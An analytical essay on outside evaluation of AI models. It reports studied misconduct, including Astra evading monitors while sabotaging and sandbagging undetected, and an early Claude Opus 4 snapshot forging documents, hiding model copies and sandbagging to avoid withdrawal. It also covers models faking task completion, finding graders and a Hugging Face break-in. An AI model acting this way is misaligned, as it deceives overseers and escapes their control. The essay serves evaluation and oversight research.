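A search of the trace finds only what the model has written. This is the central argument in the case for white-box access that Apollo Research published in May 2026 with AVERI, an institute that works on auditing AI companies. Its main example is Anthropic's study of Mythos Preview, in which the model wrote about being evaluated in 0.8% of cases. Anthropic also used probes to examine the model's activations, the numbers that pass through its network as it works, and found unwritten signs of awareness in 6.5% of cases. Probes are small classifiers trained on contrasting sets of prompts to recognise a given concept in the activations. Another Anthropic method, which turns activations into text, showed signs of awareness 16% of the time when the model had not mentioned it.

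Anthropic used a technique called steering to suppress the internal patterns associated with evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. This increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour. Outside evaluators with black-box access cannot repeat such an experiment.

Apollo therefore asks that evaluators receive at least the raw trace, activations, the ability to fine-tune the model, and versions of it with fewer safeguards. If a developer uses steering in its own tests, Apollo wants outside evaluators to get an equivalent tool. More generally, it wants outside evaluators to have the same access as the developer's own testers unless the developer can show that outsiders do not need it. The EU's code of practice already treats reasoning traces and, where appropriate, activations as part of adequate access for in-house evaluators.

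Apollo makes a strong case about what reasoning traces can miss, but one of its premises goes beyond the evidence. Apollo says evaluators must assume that awareness of being tested is always present and materially affects every black-box result. Meta found a measurable effect in only a few of its tests, and Apollo's own analysis of GPT-5 found no consistent one. These comparisons rely on what the model wrote, so they could miss an effect of unwritten awareness. But they do not show that awareness affects every result, so Apollo's assumption is better understood as a precaution.

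White-box results can also mislead. A probe may respond to features that tests happen to share, such as an artificial writing style, and suppressing a pattern inside a model may change more than its beliefs about being tested. Evaluators would need time to check for both problems. Apollo has an interest in the outcome, since it would use the access it is asking for, but that is no reason to dismiss its case, particularly as the most striking numbers come from a developer.

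### The decline in Astra's monitorability

The value of trace access depends on how much a model writes in its trace. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines monitorability as whether a monitor can predict some property of a model's behaviour from, for example, its reasoning. Prediction can fail because the relevant information is missing or because the monitor cannot understand it. A trace need not record everything, since a monitor that knows two times two is four can still follow a calculation that leaves out that step.

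OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. In tests where nobody asked Astra to hide anything, most of the decline came from shorter traces, including more that were empty or nearly empty. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote long traces. It remained in a few tests because Astra gave a seemingly independent reason for an answer that a planted hint had influenced.

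Astra is also much better than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave the models questions along with instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens (several hundred words), GPT-5.5 complied 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. In one case, OpenAI asked Astra a factual question and told it to think about anything else. Astra answered correctly, but its trace described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, so a reader would learn nothing from it about how the model reached the answer.

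This question needed recall and little reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning it needs for a harder task inside unrelated text. But Astra can do considerably more without written reasoning than earlier models could, so this reassurance applies to fewer tasks.

When OpenAI instructed Astra to secretly underperform, or sandbag, Astra could do so without being caught, even by monitors designed to detect sandbagging. Sabotage was easier to catch. In tests where Astra had to disable monitoring or copy protected weights while doing a normal coding job, it often got past monitors that read only its reasoning, but almost never got past a sensitive monitor that also had access to its actions. Reading a model's reasoning has therefore become less useful for detecting sandbagging, which is where evaluators need it most because actions reveal little.

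As a simplified example, suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to be sandbagging or honest, and an honest model always produces a clean trace. If a monitor catches 80% of sandbagging, a clean trace lowers the probability of sandbagging from 50% to about 17%. If it catches only 30%, the probability falls to about 41%. An incriminating trace would be equally strong evidence of sandbagging in either case.

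OpenAI stresses that these were mostly tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra violates restrictions less often than Sol. When it replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, it found 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. In June, however, METR had called Sol's fairly open misbehaviour reassuring, because it suggested OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it could become more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Astra's result fits this description, but it also fits OpenAI's view that its alignment training worked. METR thought a normal evaluation before release could not settle such a question, which would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

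Nobody has fully explained the decline. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning during training, and that architectural changes did not cause the model's greater control over the trace. Even so, Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly. They worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until models' reasoning became completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

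### Developers' reasons for hiding traces

The commercial reason for withholding raw reasoning traces is that a competitor could use them to train its own model. This is a good reason to keep them from the public, but a weaker one to keep them from a handful of evaluators under confidentiality agreements.

OpenAI says that sensitive access requires strict security measures, which it keeps updating. The concern is legitimate, since each additional reader makes a leak more likely. But OpenAI has given raw reasoning traces to METR and, for two days, to Apollo, so security does not rule out access. Access to activations and fine-tuning is harder to provide securely. Apollo proposes isolated environments for this work but leaves the technical details to the research community.

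Secrecy may also help keep traces accurate. Guan and colleagues write that OpenAI tries not to apply strong training pressure to the reasoning, so that it remains informative. If customers could read every trace, a company would be tempted to train away embarrassing remarks, and the model might learn to leave them out while behaving as before. Showing traces to evaluators creates much less temptation, as long as the developer does not respond to their findings by training on the traces.

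The claim that evaluators do not need the reasoning is the least persuasive, because developers rely on it themselves. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra covers the full reasoning, and Meta used Muse Spark's traces to judge whether awareness had distorted its tests. Meta also said it could not compare Muse Spark directly with competitors' models on this point because it lacked access to their full reasoning. Developers are unlikely to show each other their traces, so an outside evaluator with access to several companies' models is the obvious one to make that comparison.

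## Do findings on an early version hold for the released model?

The reasoning traces that evaluators study often come from a different version of a model than the one the public gets, because developers may keep training the model until shortly before release. The released product may also have filters that block dangerous requests, which the evaluators' version may lack. The developer chooses which snapshot to share, and outsiders who see only one cannot tell how typical it is.

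Anthropic tested several versions of Claude Opus 4 before releasing it in May 2025, including helpful-only versions. Some scored higher on tests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and others on tests of hacking or autonomous work. Anthropic included the scores of every version tested in the report it used to decide which safeguards the model needed, and called this a conservative approach. It based the final decision on the abilities of the near-final versions and on trends during training.

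Counting findings from every snapshot is a sensible precaution for capabilities, because a skill found in one snapshot could probably be recovered in another. It works less well for propensities, because training can remove a bad tendency, and a developer that always judged a model by its worst snapshot would get no credit for that.

### From snapshot to product

Applying a snapshot's results to the released model means assuming that later training did not change the behaviour much. Suppose a snapshot deceives in 10% of runs. With 3,000 independent runs, an evaluator can estimate that rate to within about one percentage point. But if later training multiplies the rate by k, the released model's rate is 10% × k, and more runs of the snapshot provide no information about k.

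If the developer fixes a fault after the evaluator tests an early version, the evaluator's finding overstates the problem in the released model. If later training makes the fault worse, the finding understates it. The evaluator would miss a fault that appears only after the early version. To estimate how much a fault has changed, the evaluator has to test both versions or know what the developer changed, and before release it needs the developer's help to do either.

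Some faults appear or grow during training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol had begun, while in training, to leave notes advising its future versions to hide errors from the user. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra's control over what it writes in its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. An evaluator who read the reasoning of an early Astra snapshot would probably have trusted the final model's reasoning too much.

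Testing an early version gives the developer more time to fix what the evaluator finds, but a late snapshot is better evidence about the released model.

### The Claude Opus 4 snapshot

Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception, hoping to reduce blind spots in its own assessment. Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. The snapshot tried harder than earlier models to subvert its developers' intentions, and sometimes kept up its deception when asked about it. It could also deliberately underperform when it learned that a high score would lead to its withdrawal.

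In the most extreme run, the model worked for a fictional farming company. It forged a "legally binding" ten-year commitment to animal welfare, with fake signatures from regulators and shareholders, and drafted a matching press release. It also hid copies of a model file and wrote scripts meant to keep restoring its preferred settings. The plan would probably have failed even in the simulation, because the model misconfigured one of the scripts.

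Apollo did not think the snapshot could cause catastrophic harm, and found it less able than two earlier Claude models to sabotage other AI systems. But the snapshot deceived so often when deception was useful that Apollo advised against deploying it "either internally or externally".

Anthropic published this advice in its system card and replied that it had seen much the same in its own tests. It thought the main cause was that the snapshot obeyed harmful instructions in its system prompt, the standing instructions that a business gives a model before users talk to it. While investigating, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It did not think this was the sole cause, and said it had needed several changes to the training to correct the problem.

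Anthropic also objected to parts of Apollo's method. It said that most of the tests told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", that none used an ordinary prompt for a helpful and honest assistant, and that names such as "SocialMedia Co." made the scenarios artificial. It still called the increase over Claude Sonnet 3.7 highly concerning.

There is good evidence that the final model improved in some respects. When a system prompt asked early snapshots to sell sham medical products through a health-advice app, they complied almost every time, whereas the final model complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models. However, if the model believed it had already begun to escape from Anthropic's servers, it would generally carry on. Anthropic tried to correct this only very late in training, and the behaviour was still largely present in the final model.

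Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests for the final version. It relied on similar scenarios in its own automated audit, and believed the model now behaved roughly in line with other deployed models. One commenter in *anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, found it strange that Anthropic had received such advice and not brought Apollo back for the final tests. The commenter thought companies that neither admit such risks nor try to reduce them were far worse.

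Apollo Research compared the released model with the early snapshot in *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming*, published on 19 June 2025, four weeks after the release. Whether the earlier findings held depended on the prompt. When Apollo gave the model only a goal, or in one test no goal at all, the released version schemed about half as often as the snapshot. When the prompt also said that nothing else mattered, the two versions' rates did not differ significantly.

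This second result does not fit well with Anthropic's explanation. If the snapshot schemed mainly because it was too obedient, correcting that fault should also have reduced scheming under insistent prompts. One possible reason it did not is that Anthropic trained the model to resist harmful instructions, and the goals Apollo gave it, such as promoting renewable energy, were not harmful in themselves.

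Particular behaviours can also change while the average stays the same. Under the insistent prompt, the released model schemed less on four of Apollo's seven tests and more on the other three. Under the milder prompt, it schemed less on five and more on one. If Anthropic meant to compare Opus 4 with its own deployed models, its estimate was also somewhat optimistic, since even the lower rate under the milder prompt was higher than that of every Claude Sonnet model Apollo tested.

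Apollo remained unsure whether its advice had been right or too cautious. It had not known how Anthropic trained the model, what safety level Anthropic had assigned to it, or what safeguards Anthropic had applied or planned. Apollo now says a more accurate recommendation would have been to investigate where the scheming came from and do more safety training before deployment. It intended its original advice to apply only to the snapshot, but some readers misunderstood it.

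The published record does not show how much Apollo's work contributed to the fixes. Anthropic had observed the problem internally and might have corrected it anyway.

### What Apollo's list says about versions

The table below gives the versions as Apollo Research describes them in its list of system-card assessments. The list does not yet cover Astra, so that row comes from OpenAI's system card.

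| Date | Developer and model | Version tested | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | OpenAI, GPT-4o | Not specified | Unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming |
| September 2024 | OpenAI, o1-preview and o1-mini | Not specified | o1-preview had the basic skills for simple scheming |
| December 2024 | OpenAI, o1 | Not specified | Capable of basic scheming, and used it as a strategy |
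| February 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-4.5 | Not specified | Lower scheming risk than o1 |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini | Not specified | Schemed less than o1, but still sandbagged and sabotaged tasks to further their goals |
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | "early Opus 4 snapshot" | More strategic deception than any frontier model Apollo had studied |
| August 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5 | "gpt-5-thinking" | Deceptive in some scenarios |
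| September 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | "model snapshot" | Sandbagging and strong evaluation awareness |
| November 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Not specified | Sometimes falsified data, but was probably not capable of catastrophic harm through scheming |
| December 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5.2 | "gpt-5.2-thinking" | Comparable to other recent models |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | "near-final checkpoint", described as representative | Near-perfect scores on tests of ability to sabotage AI research |
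| February 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | "checkpoint" | No formal assessment |
| March 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Thinking | "near-final checkpoint" | Low rates of covert deception, sandbagging and sabotage |
| April 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | "representative final checkpoint" | No evidence of substantially higher risk than comparison models |
| May 2026 | Meta, Muse Spark | Not specified | Highest evaluation awareness Apollo had observed |
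| July 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | Not specified | No evidence of substantially higher risk than comparison models |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | "near-final, representative version" | Falsified data in 0.17% of runs of one test, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol |

Only six of the sixteen entries in Apollo's list identify the version as a snapshot or checkpoint. The others give just the model's name, so a reader cannot tell whether Apollo had the finished model.

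Calling an early version "representative" amounts to claiming that k is close to 1. Apollo can partly check this by comparing checkpoints, as it did with GPT-5.5, but the developer is much better placed to know what will change before release. The word also describes only the version tested, not how informative the test results are. Apollo did not consider Astra's low rate of falsification substantial evidence that the model was aligned, because the model often recognised tests and Apollo had little time.

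### Assessing a whole training run

Testing the exact model that the public gets would avoid having to assume that findings on an early version still hold, but scheming may be hardest to detect in the final model. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outsiders examine how the model developed, including its intermediate checkpoints, its training data and the developer's responses to warning signs.

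In Apollo's argument, a scheming model escapes detection only if it is good enough at choosing when to misbehave that it never does anything blatant under supervision. Evaluators must also be unable to understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other situations. A model may not yet meet both conditions halfway through training, so its scheming could be visible for a while and disappear later, either because training removed it or because the model learned to hide it.

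Suppose four successive checkpoints deceive in 2%, 30%, 28% and 1% of runs. An evaluator who saw only the last would report that the model is well behaved, while one who saw all four would ask what the developer did between the third and fourth. The drop would be reassuring if the developer had repaired a faulty reward, but more worrying if the developer had trained the model on examples of nicer-sounding reasoning.

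Checkpoint evaluations need the least access of the three levels of assessment Apollo describes. The evaluator can send tests for the developer to run or query the checkpoints directly. Direct querying is more useful because it allows follow-up tests. Either way, the evaluator needs the raw reasoning traces.

Data inspections cover the examples, tasks and rewards that the developer used in training, and records of the model's responses. They could show whether the model schemed during training and was rewarded for it, which tests on a checkpoint cannot establish. They could also show whether a fault came from one bad dataset or from a pressure present in hundreds of tasks. This was unclear for Claude Opus 4, because Anthropic blamed a missing dataset for part of the problem and outsiders could not check how large that part was.

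Process reviews examine the developer's decisions. Each time a developer sees bad behaviour and adjusts the training, it selects for models that do not show that behaviour. Each adjustment may be reasonable, but after enough of them the model may have been trained to look good on the signs the developer watches. Apollo suggests that developers keep a log of what they saw and how they responded, and share it, redacted where necessary.

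The main obstacle to outside access is commercial secrecy. Some secrets are valuable only in bulk, such as training data or millions of words of reasoning. Developers can protect these by making evaluators work on company computers and limiting how much they can copy. Other secrets, such as the design of an algorithm, fit in a few sentences, so once an evaluator has learned one, the developer must rely on a confidentiality agreement. Apollo proposes starting with older training runs, or with the data from between two checkpoints that behave very differently.

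Apollo concedes that nobody yet knows how to assess models for scheming during training well. No scheming model has been found in the wild to practise on. Evaluators need access to training runs to develop the methods, but developers have little reason to grant it until the methods exist. It is also unclear how much corrective training is too much. Apollo thinks scheming is probably easier to detect during training, but is very uncertain. It plans to carry out such assessments itself.

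Much of the proposed work can run alongside training, so it need not delay a release as testing at the end might. Developers already do some of it themselves, as Anthropic did with its snapshots of Opus 4, which suggests that outsiders could at least evaluate checkpoints. Apollo's embedded work at OpenAI will cover models throughout training, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

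### Models that stay inside the company

Tests timed to a release come late for a model that its developer already uses internally, and never happen for one that the developer does not release. Apollo's advice against deploying the Opus 4 snapshot also covered internal use. A model that writes code or runs experiments inside the company can do damage there. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two examples of what a misaligned model might do: start running copies of itself without permission, or try to corrupt the model that will replace it.

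In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo points out that testing a final checkpoint could not have prevented this, because the break-in happened much earlier in development. OpenAI has since tightened its rules for internal work. For Astra, it required alignment tests before internal use, then a period of restricted use, and it monitored every task in which the model used tools. It paused work that did not meet the new requirements.

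Outsiders would need a different kind of access to check such arrangements. Staff inside a company may use one version this week and another the next, so there may be no finished product to compare with a snapshot. Risk also depends on whether the company's monitoring covers every use of the model, and how staff respond to alarms. Evaluators can test those controls directly. In March 2026, METR reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research published a similar exercise at OpenAI in October. A weakness in a monitor matters for every model it covers, so findings like these stay useful when the model changes, although a more capable model may find weaknesses the testers missed.

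## What did joint authorship change in OpenAI and Apollo's 2025 scheming study?

Apollo learned how training had changed Claude Opus 4 only by testing the public model after its release. In another project that year, Apollo and OpenAI trained two of OpenAI's models not to scheme, and Apollo tested them before and after the training. They published the work jointly in September 2025, and Apollo Research summarised it in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025).

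The project grew out of Apollo's December 2024 report that OpenAI's o1 was capable of basic scheming. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, recalled in *Can We Stop AI Deception?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that OpenAI then approached Apollo and suggested that they work out together how to reduce it. The two organisations wanted to know whether training could do this, and whether they could tell a model that had stopped scheming from one that had learned to hide it.

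### Counting covert actions

Apollo did not think current models could pursue hidden goals consistently over long periods, so the researchers measured covert actions instead, using 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. Most scenarios took the model five to ten steps.

One evaluation gives the model a long checklist to work through item by item. Models often did about ten items and then claimed to have finished. Another sets an impossible programming task, such as compressing a file further than is possible. Some models claimed success and invented a "quantum" algorithm to explain it. Some scenarios give the model a goal that deception would serve and others rely on preferences it acquired in training, but none includes an instruction to deceive anyone.

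Researchers could score almost all of these tests from the model's actions. But a confused model can also take the wrong action, so Apollo staff read the reasoning behind every flagged run and counted only the cases where the model had clearly chosen to deceive. This took about six people several days, according to Hobbhahn (2025) in *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk about the study. He estimated that a looser standard would roughly double every rate. If so, the proportional effect of the training would stay about the same.

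### The training method

OpenAI had developed the method, deliberative alignment, in 2024. It teaches a model to reason about a written set of rules before it acts. For this study, the rules filled about a page. They forbade covert actions and strategic deception, and required the model to refuse and explain the conflict if it could not comply. They also ruled out excuses such as having a good cause.

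The training had four steps:

1. The researchers showed the model the rules and ran it through the training scenarios.
2. They kept only the runs in which it acted honestly and gave the rules as its reason.
3. They fine-tuned the model on those runs with the rules removed, so that it had to learn them.
4. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for its actions and ignoring its reasoning.

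The last step ignores the reasoning so that it stays informative, though Hobbhahn acknowledged that the fine-tuning step still puts some pressure on it.

The training scenarios all tempted the model to break a rule secretly because the task was otherwise impossible. The researchers mixed in nearly identical scenarios with an honest solution, so that the model could not succeed by refusing everything. The tests covered other kinds of misbehaviour, including sabotage, sandbagging and cheating, so a model that had only memorised the training scenarios would have done badly.

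The researchers also finalized the rules after about a month and never revised them in response to test results. Hobbhahn told The Cognitive Revolution that they could otherwise have ended up writing rules to fit the tests.

### What the training achieved

| Measure | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions across the 26 evaluations | o3 | 13.0% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions across the 26 evaluations | o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
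| Deception in realistic chats | Not stated | 31.4% | 14.2% |
| Reasoning that mentions being evaluated | o3 | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Reasoning that mentions being evaluated | o4-mini | 0.9% | 5.5% |

A thirtyfold fall is a very good result for such narrow training, but the training only halved the rate in OpenAI's internal test of realistic chats. OpenAI built this test to represent real use of its products, including cases where ChatGPT claims to have finished a task that it has not. OpenAI warns that the two sets of figures come from different methods, and says it does not fully understand why the reduction was smaller. One possible reason is that the model recognised the artificial tests more easily.

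The remaining failures were rare but serious. Hobbhahn told the podcast 80,000 Hours that in most of them the model reasoned as if it had never heard of the rules. In others it cited the right rule, concluded that it must not lie, and then lied. Very occasionally it made up a rule that allowed lying.

The researchers also tested anti-scheming training on a model that already had a bad goal. They trained o4-mini to secretly sabotage its successor, "GPT-5", although it never had access to the real GPT-5. This also made the model more likely to act covertly in unrelated situations. Anti-scheming training then largely suppressed the hidden goal, but Apollo could still find cases where the model pursued it. In some runs, the model sabotaged its successor openly and emailed people to tell them. Hobbhahn counted this as progress, because people can respond to sabotage they can see.

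These experiments leave out the hardest case, in which a model knows it is in training and might play along to protect its goal. The researchers did not make the model resist its training.

The effect also weakened a little with later training. After the anti-scheming training, the researchers trained o4-mini further in skills such as coding, using more than a hundred times as much computing power. Covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, and the share of runs in which the model cited the rules fell from 81.5% to 65.8%. A developer that trained a model in this order would need to test it again at the end.

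### Did the models only learn to recognise tests?

After the training, both models more often mentioned being evaluated. Experiments that edited o3's reasoning showed that awareness of a test makes it behave better, but the effect was too small to explain the whole improvement. Inserting remarks about testing cut covert actions by only about a quarter. If awareness had the same effect on the trained o3, and the model suspected a test in every run, its rate of covert actions would have fallen from 13% to about 10%.

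The training may have made the model react more strongly when it suspected a test. In the extreme case, the only change would be that it was honest whenever it recognised a test. To produce the fall from 13% to 0.4%, it would then have to recognise about 97% of the tests in which it would otherwise have deceived, but it mentioned being evaluated in only 4.5% of runs. The extreme case is still possible, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down, but it requires a lot of unwritten awareness. Hobbhahn thought awareness of being tested probably explained a minority of the improvement.

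Apollo and OpenAI also studied test awareness in an experimental OpenAI model that had no anti-scheming training. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being evaluated rose from 2.0% at an early checkpoint to 20.6% at a late one, during reinforcement learning meant to improve its capabilities. This suggests that ordinary training can make models much more aware of tests, even without training related to honesty. Comparing successive public models could not have shown this as clearly, because they differ in many other ways.

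In some runs, the late checkpoint searched the computer for the program that would grade it before looking at the task. Hobbhahn guessed that some training environments had accidentally left such programs where the model could find them, so searching was rewarded. He did not know how OpenAI had set up the training and could not check, so Apollo could measure the change between the checkpoints but not find its cause.

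Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 twelve days after the study appeared. The model recognised that it was being tested in 54% of runs, by Apollo's strictest measure. Hobbhahn said he could no longer trust the numbers for that model.

### Who did what

OpenAI says it led most of the model training and provided the infrastructure. Apollo led the evaluations and the analysis, built training environments and connected its tools to OpenAI's systems. Both teams had the training and test data. OpenAI also let Apollo read the raw reasoning of o3 and o4-mini for the length of the project, which Hobbhahn put at about six months, but limited how fast Apollo could query the models.

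Much of the study depended on this cooperation, although outsiders could have attempted a weaker version of most parts.

| Part of the study | What it needed from OpenAI | What an outsider could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring covert actions in released models | Ordinary access | The same, scoring the model's actions |
| Confirming that a covert action was deliberate | Raw reasoning traces | Change the model's incentives and compare the rates |
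| Training o3 and o4-mini not to scheme | The models and the systems to train them | Try the method on a model with public weights |
| Planting a hidden goal | The same | The same experiment on a model with public weights |
| Editing remarks about tests | The ability to rewrite a trace and let the model continue from it | The same experiment on a model with public weights |
| Comparing checkpoints from one training run | Two unreleased snapshots | Compare successive public models |
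| Testing on realistic chats | OpenAI's internal test | Build a similar test from public conversations |

An outsider could use a model with public weights to test whether deliberative alignment can reduce covert actions at all. But the results would not show how well it works on OpenAI's models, which were trained differently and have far more users.

Apollo needed OpenAI's help to get evidence on whether anybody can train covert behaviour out of a leading model. It did not need that help for the broad finding that leading models sometimes deceive, because it also tested models from Google, Anthropic and xAI and found covert behaviour in those too.

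Over six months with the traces, Apollo also learned how hard they can be to read. Even before the anti-scheming training, o3 left out connecting words and used others, such as "disclaim", "vantage" and "overshadow", in ways that Apollo could not confidently interpret. Traces could run to many pages without reaching a clear conclusion, and the longest was about as long as *Macbeth*. One contained a poem unrelated to the task. Hobbhahn believed that nobody outside OpenAI had studied such traces in this much detail. An evaluator who has them for only two days, as Apollo did with GPT-6 Astra, has little time to learn a model's vocabulary.

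Apollo remained an outsider in other ways. It chose the name "GPT-5" for the hidden-goal experiment to make the scenario realistic, and Hobbhahn said he did not know at the time that OpenAI was building the real GPT-5.

When they announced the study, neither organisation said who had chosen o3 and o4-mini, whether Apollo was paid, or whether OpenAI could review or block the text. OpenAI's usual terms for outside testers require its approval before they publish. Joint authorship may have made that requirement unnecessary, because co-authors normally have to agree on a paper before it appears. It probably also gave Apollo more control over the wording than it has over a system card, which the developer writes.

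### What rivals found from outside

OpenAI and Anthropic tried a different arrangement in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that both companies used the ordinary developer interfaces and turned off some safety filters for each other. They exchanged results to avoid major misunderstandings, then both published their reports on 27 August.

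Anthropic and OpenAI each reported some results that favoured the other's models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were as well aligned as its own models overall, or better. It was more critical of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which helped simulated users with clearly harmful requests, including planning terrorist attacks. OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were slightly better than o3 at following a business's instructions when a user tried to override them, but less resistant than o3 and o4-mini to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

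OpenAI's scheming tests came from its work with Apollo. OpenAI ran each of 13 scenarios 100 times per model. o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest scheming rates, and o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 with reasoning turned on did worse. Overall, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had almost the same rates. The researchers had developed most of the scenarios by looking for failures in OpenAI's smaller models, so the tests may have been somewhat harder on OpenAI's models.

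In this exercise, Anthropic could not use tests that relied on private reasoning because it could not see the reasoning of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could read at least some of Claude's, and noticed that Opus 4 often avoided words associated with lying even while it planned to mislead someone. Anthropic also ran most of its tests with software it had built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made tool-use errors in about 6% of conversations, almost certainly because the setup was unfamiliar. Bowman and colleagues did not publish numbers for strategic deception, partly because their automated tester and judge handled complicated scenarios poorly.

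A rival developer does not depend on the company it tests for funding or future work, and has a commercial reason to find faults. But each company expected the other to report on its models, which could make both more cautious. Neither could learn from the exercise how a change in training would affect the other's models. Bowman and colleagues expect such closely coordinated efforts to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, because these take a lot of organising. They think publishing tests for everyone to use may work better on a large scale.

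### What the partnership did to Apollo's independence

Apollo built training environments for the anti-scheming method and then led the evaluation of whether it worked, so a good result was also a success for Apollo. The researchers fixed the rules early, and OpenAI says that different researchers built the test environments, using different methods from those behind the training. These precautions make it less likely that the thirtyfold fall came from tuning the method to the tests, but they do not remove Apollo's interest in the outcome.

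Apollo was also assessing OpenAI's models for their system cards. It assessed o3 and o4-mini, the two models in the study, in April 2025, and GPT-5 in August, a month before the study came out. OpenAI directs readers of the study to GPT-5's system card for newer results, so the research and the outside assessment were closely linked.

OpenAI already had Apollo-designed scenarios in the summer of 2025, when it ran them on Claude. If a developer trains a model on an evaluator's tests, or on very similar scenarios, a good score shows little about how the model behaves elsewhere. There is no sign that OpenAI did this with GPT-5, but anyone relying on Apollo's assessment has to trust that it did not. They would not need to if Apollo had kept its tests private.

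The two organisations published a lot of bad news, which is the best evidence that the partnership did not silence Apollo. They reported that o3 deceived deliberately in 13% of runs, that serious failures remained after the training, and that one of OpenAI's internal models had become ten times more likely to remark on being tested. Apollo concluded that the method was not sufficient for future models. OpenAI called the thirtyfold reduction a "significant win", but it also published the much weaker result on realistic chats. Hobbhahn described the project to 80,000 Hours as "a tiny step in the right direction".

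However, most of these unwelcome findings could do OpenAI little harm. Users had already complained that o3 deceived them, and six weeks before the study appeared, OpenAI had released GPT-5, which it promoted as less deceptive. The finding about test awareness concerned an experimental model that the public could not use, and it pointed to a problem for the whole industry. The paper shows that OpenAI was willing to publish unwelcome findings of this kind, but not whether either side left anything out, or what would have happened if the same findings had concerned a model that OpenAI was about to sell.

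Apollo's system-card entries on GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also include unwelcome findings. Hobbhahn said that GPT-5 was less deceptive than o3 on all of Apollo's evaluations, and credited OpenAI with work separate from the joint project. The claim is specific enough for another evaluator with the same access to check, though someone suspicious of Apollo might read it as a favour to a partner.

The partnership has also given Apollo knowledge that few others can check. According to the introduction to *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Apollo's Bronson Schoen, he may have read as much of leading models' reasoning as anyone in the world because of Apollo's "privileged access". OpenAI renewed the partnership when it published the study, and a 2026 pilot extended it by placing Apollo staff at OpenAI.

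In this study, the knowledge gained seems well worth Apollo's loss of independence. Nobody outside OpenAI could have trained o3 or compared the two checkpoints without its help, and readers can allow for Apollo's part in the work when they judge the results. The loss of independence matters more for system cards, where readers expect an outside check. OpenAI could reduce that loss by also giving raw traces to an evaluator that had no part in the training, as it did with METR for GPT-5, although METR was mainly measuring capabilities.

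## Who decides what an evaluator may publish?

OpenAI and Apollo had to agree on the text of the paper they wrote together. When an outside evaluator tests an unreleased model, its contract with the developer determines what the evaluator may publish. The contract may give the developer an approval right, which bars the evaluator from publishing until the developer agrees, or only a redaction right, which lets the developer remove confidential passages but not block the report.

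In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside evaluators. It called them illustrative and did not name the evaluators. The excerpts seem to come from at least two agreements, since the evaluator is a "Supplier" in most of the text and a "Researcher" in one passage.

### What the contracts make confidential

Suppose an evaluator tests a snapshot of an unreleased OpenAI model and finds that it switches off its own monitoring in 5% of runs.

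That result is confidential as soon as the evaluator has it. Under the supplier agreement, OpenAI's confidential information includes unreleased models, their outputs, and anything the evaluator creates or discovers by using them. This covers the 5% figure, the transcripts and the evaluator's own analysis. Depending on the agreement, the evaluator either keeps the right to use this work in research or gets that right back from OpenAI under a licence. The evaluator may not use the work commercially.

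The evaluator must also keep the finding "in strict confidence" and use it only for its work with OpenAI. It could not warn other evaluators that their tests might miss the same fault.

Before publishing, the evaluator needs written permission to disclose anything confidential and must submit the text for OpenAI's written approval. The excerpts set no deadline for OpenAI's answer and list no grounds for refusal. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but nothing in the excerpts would stop it from refusing because a finding was embarrassing.

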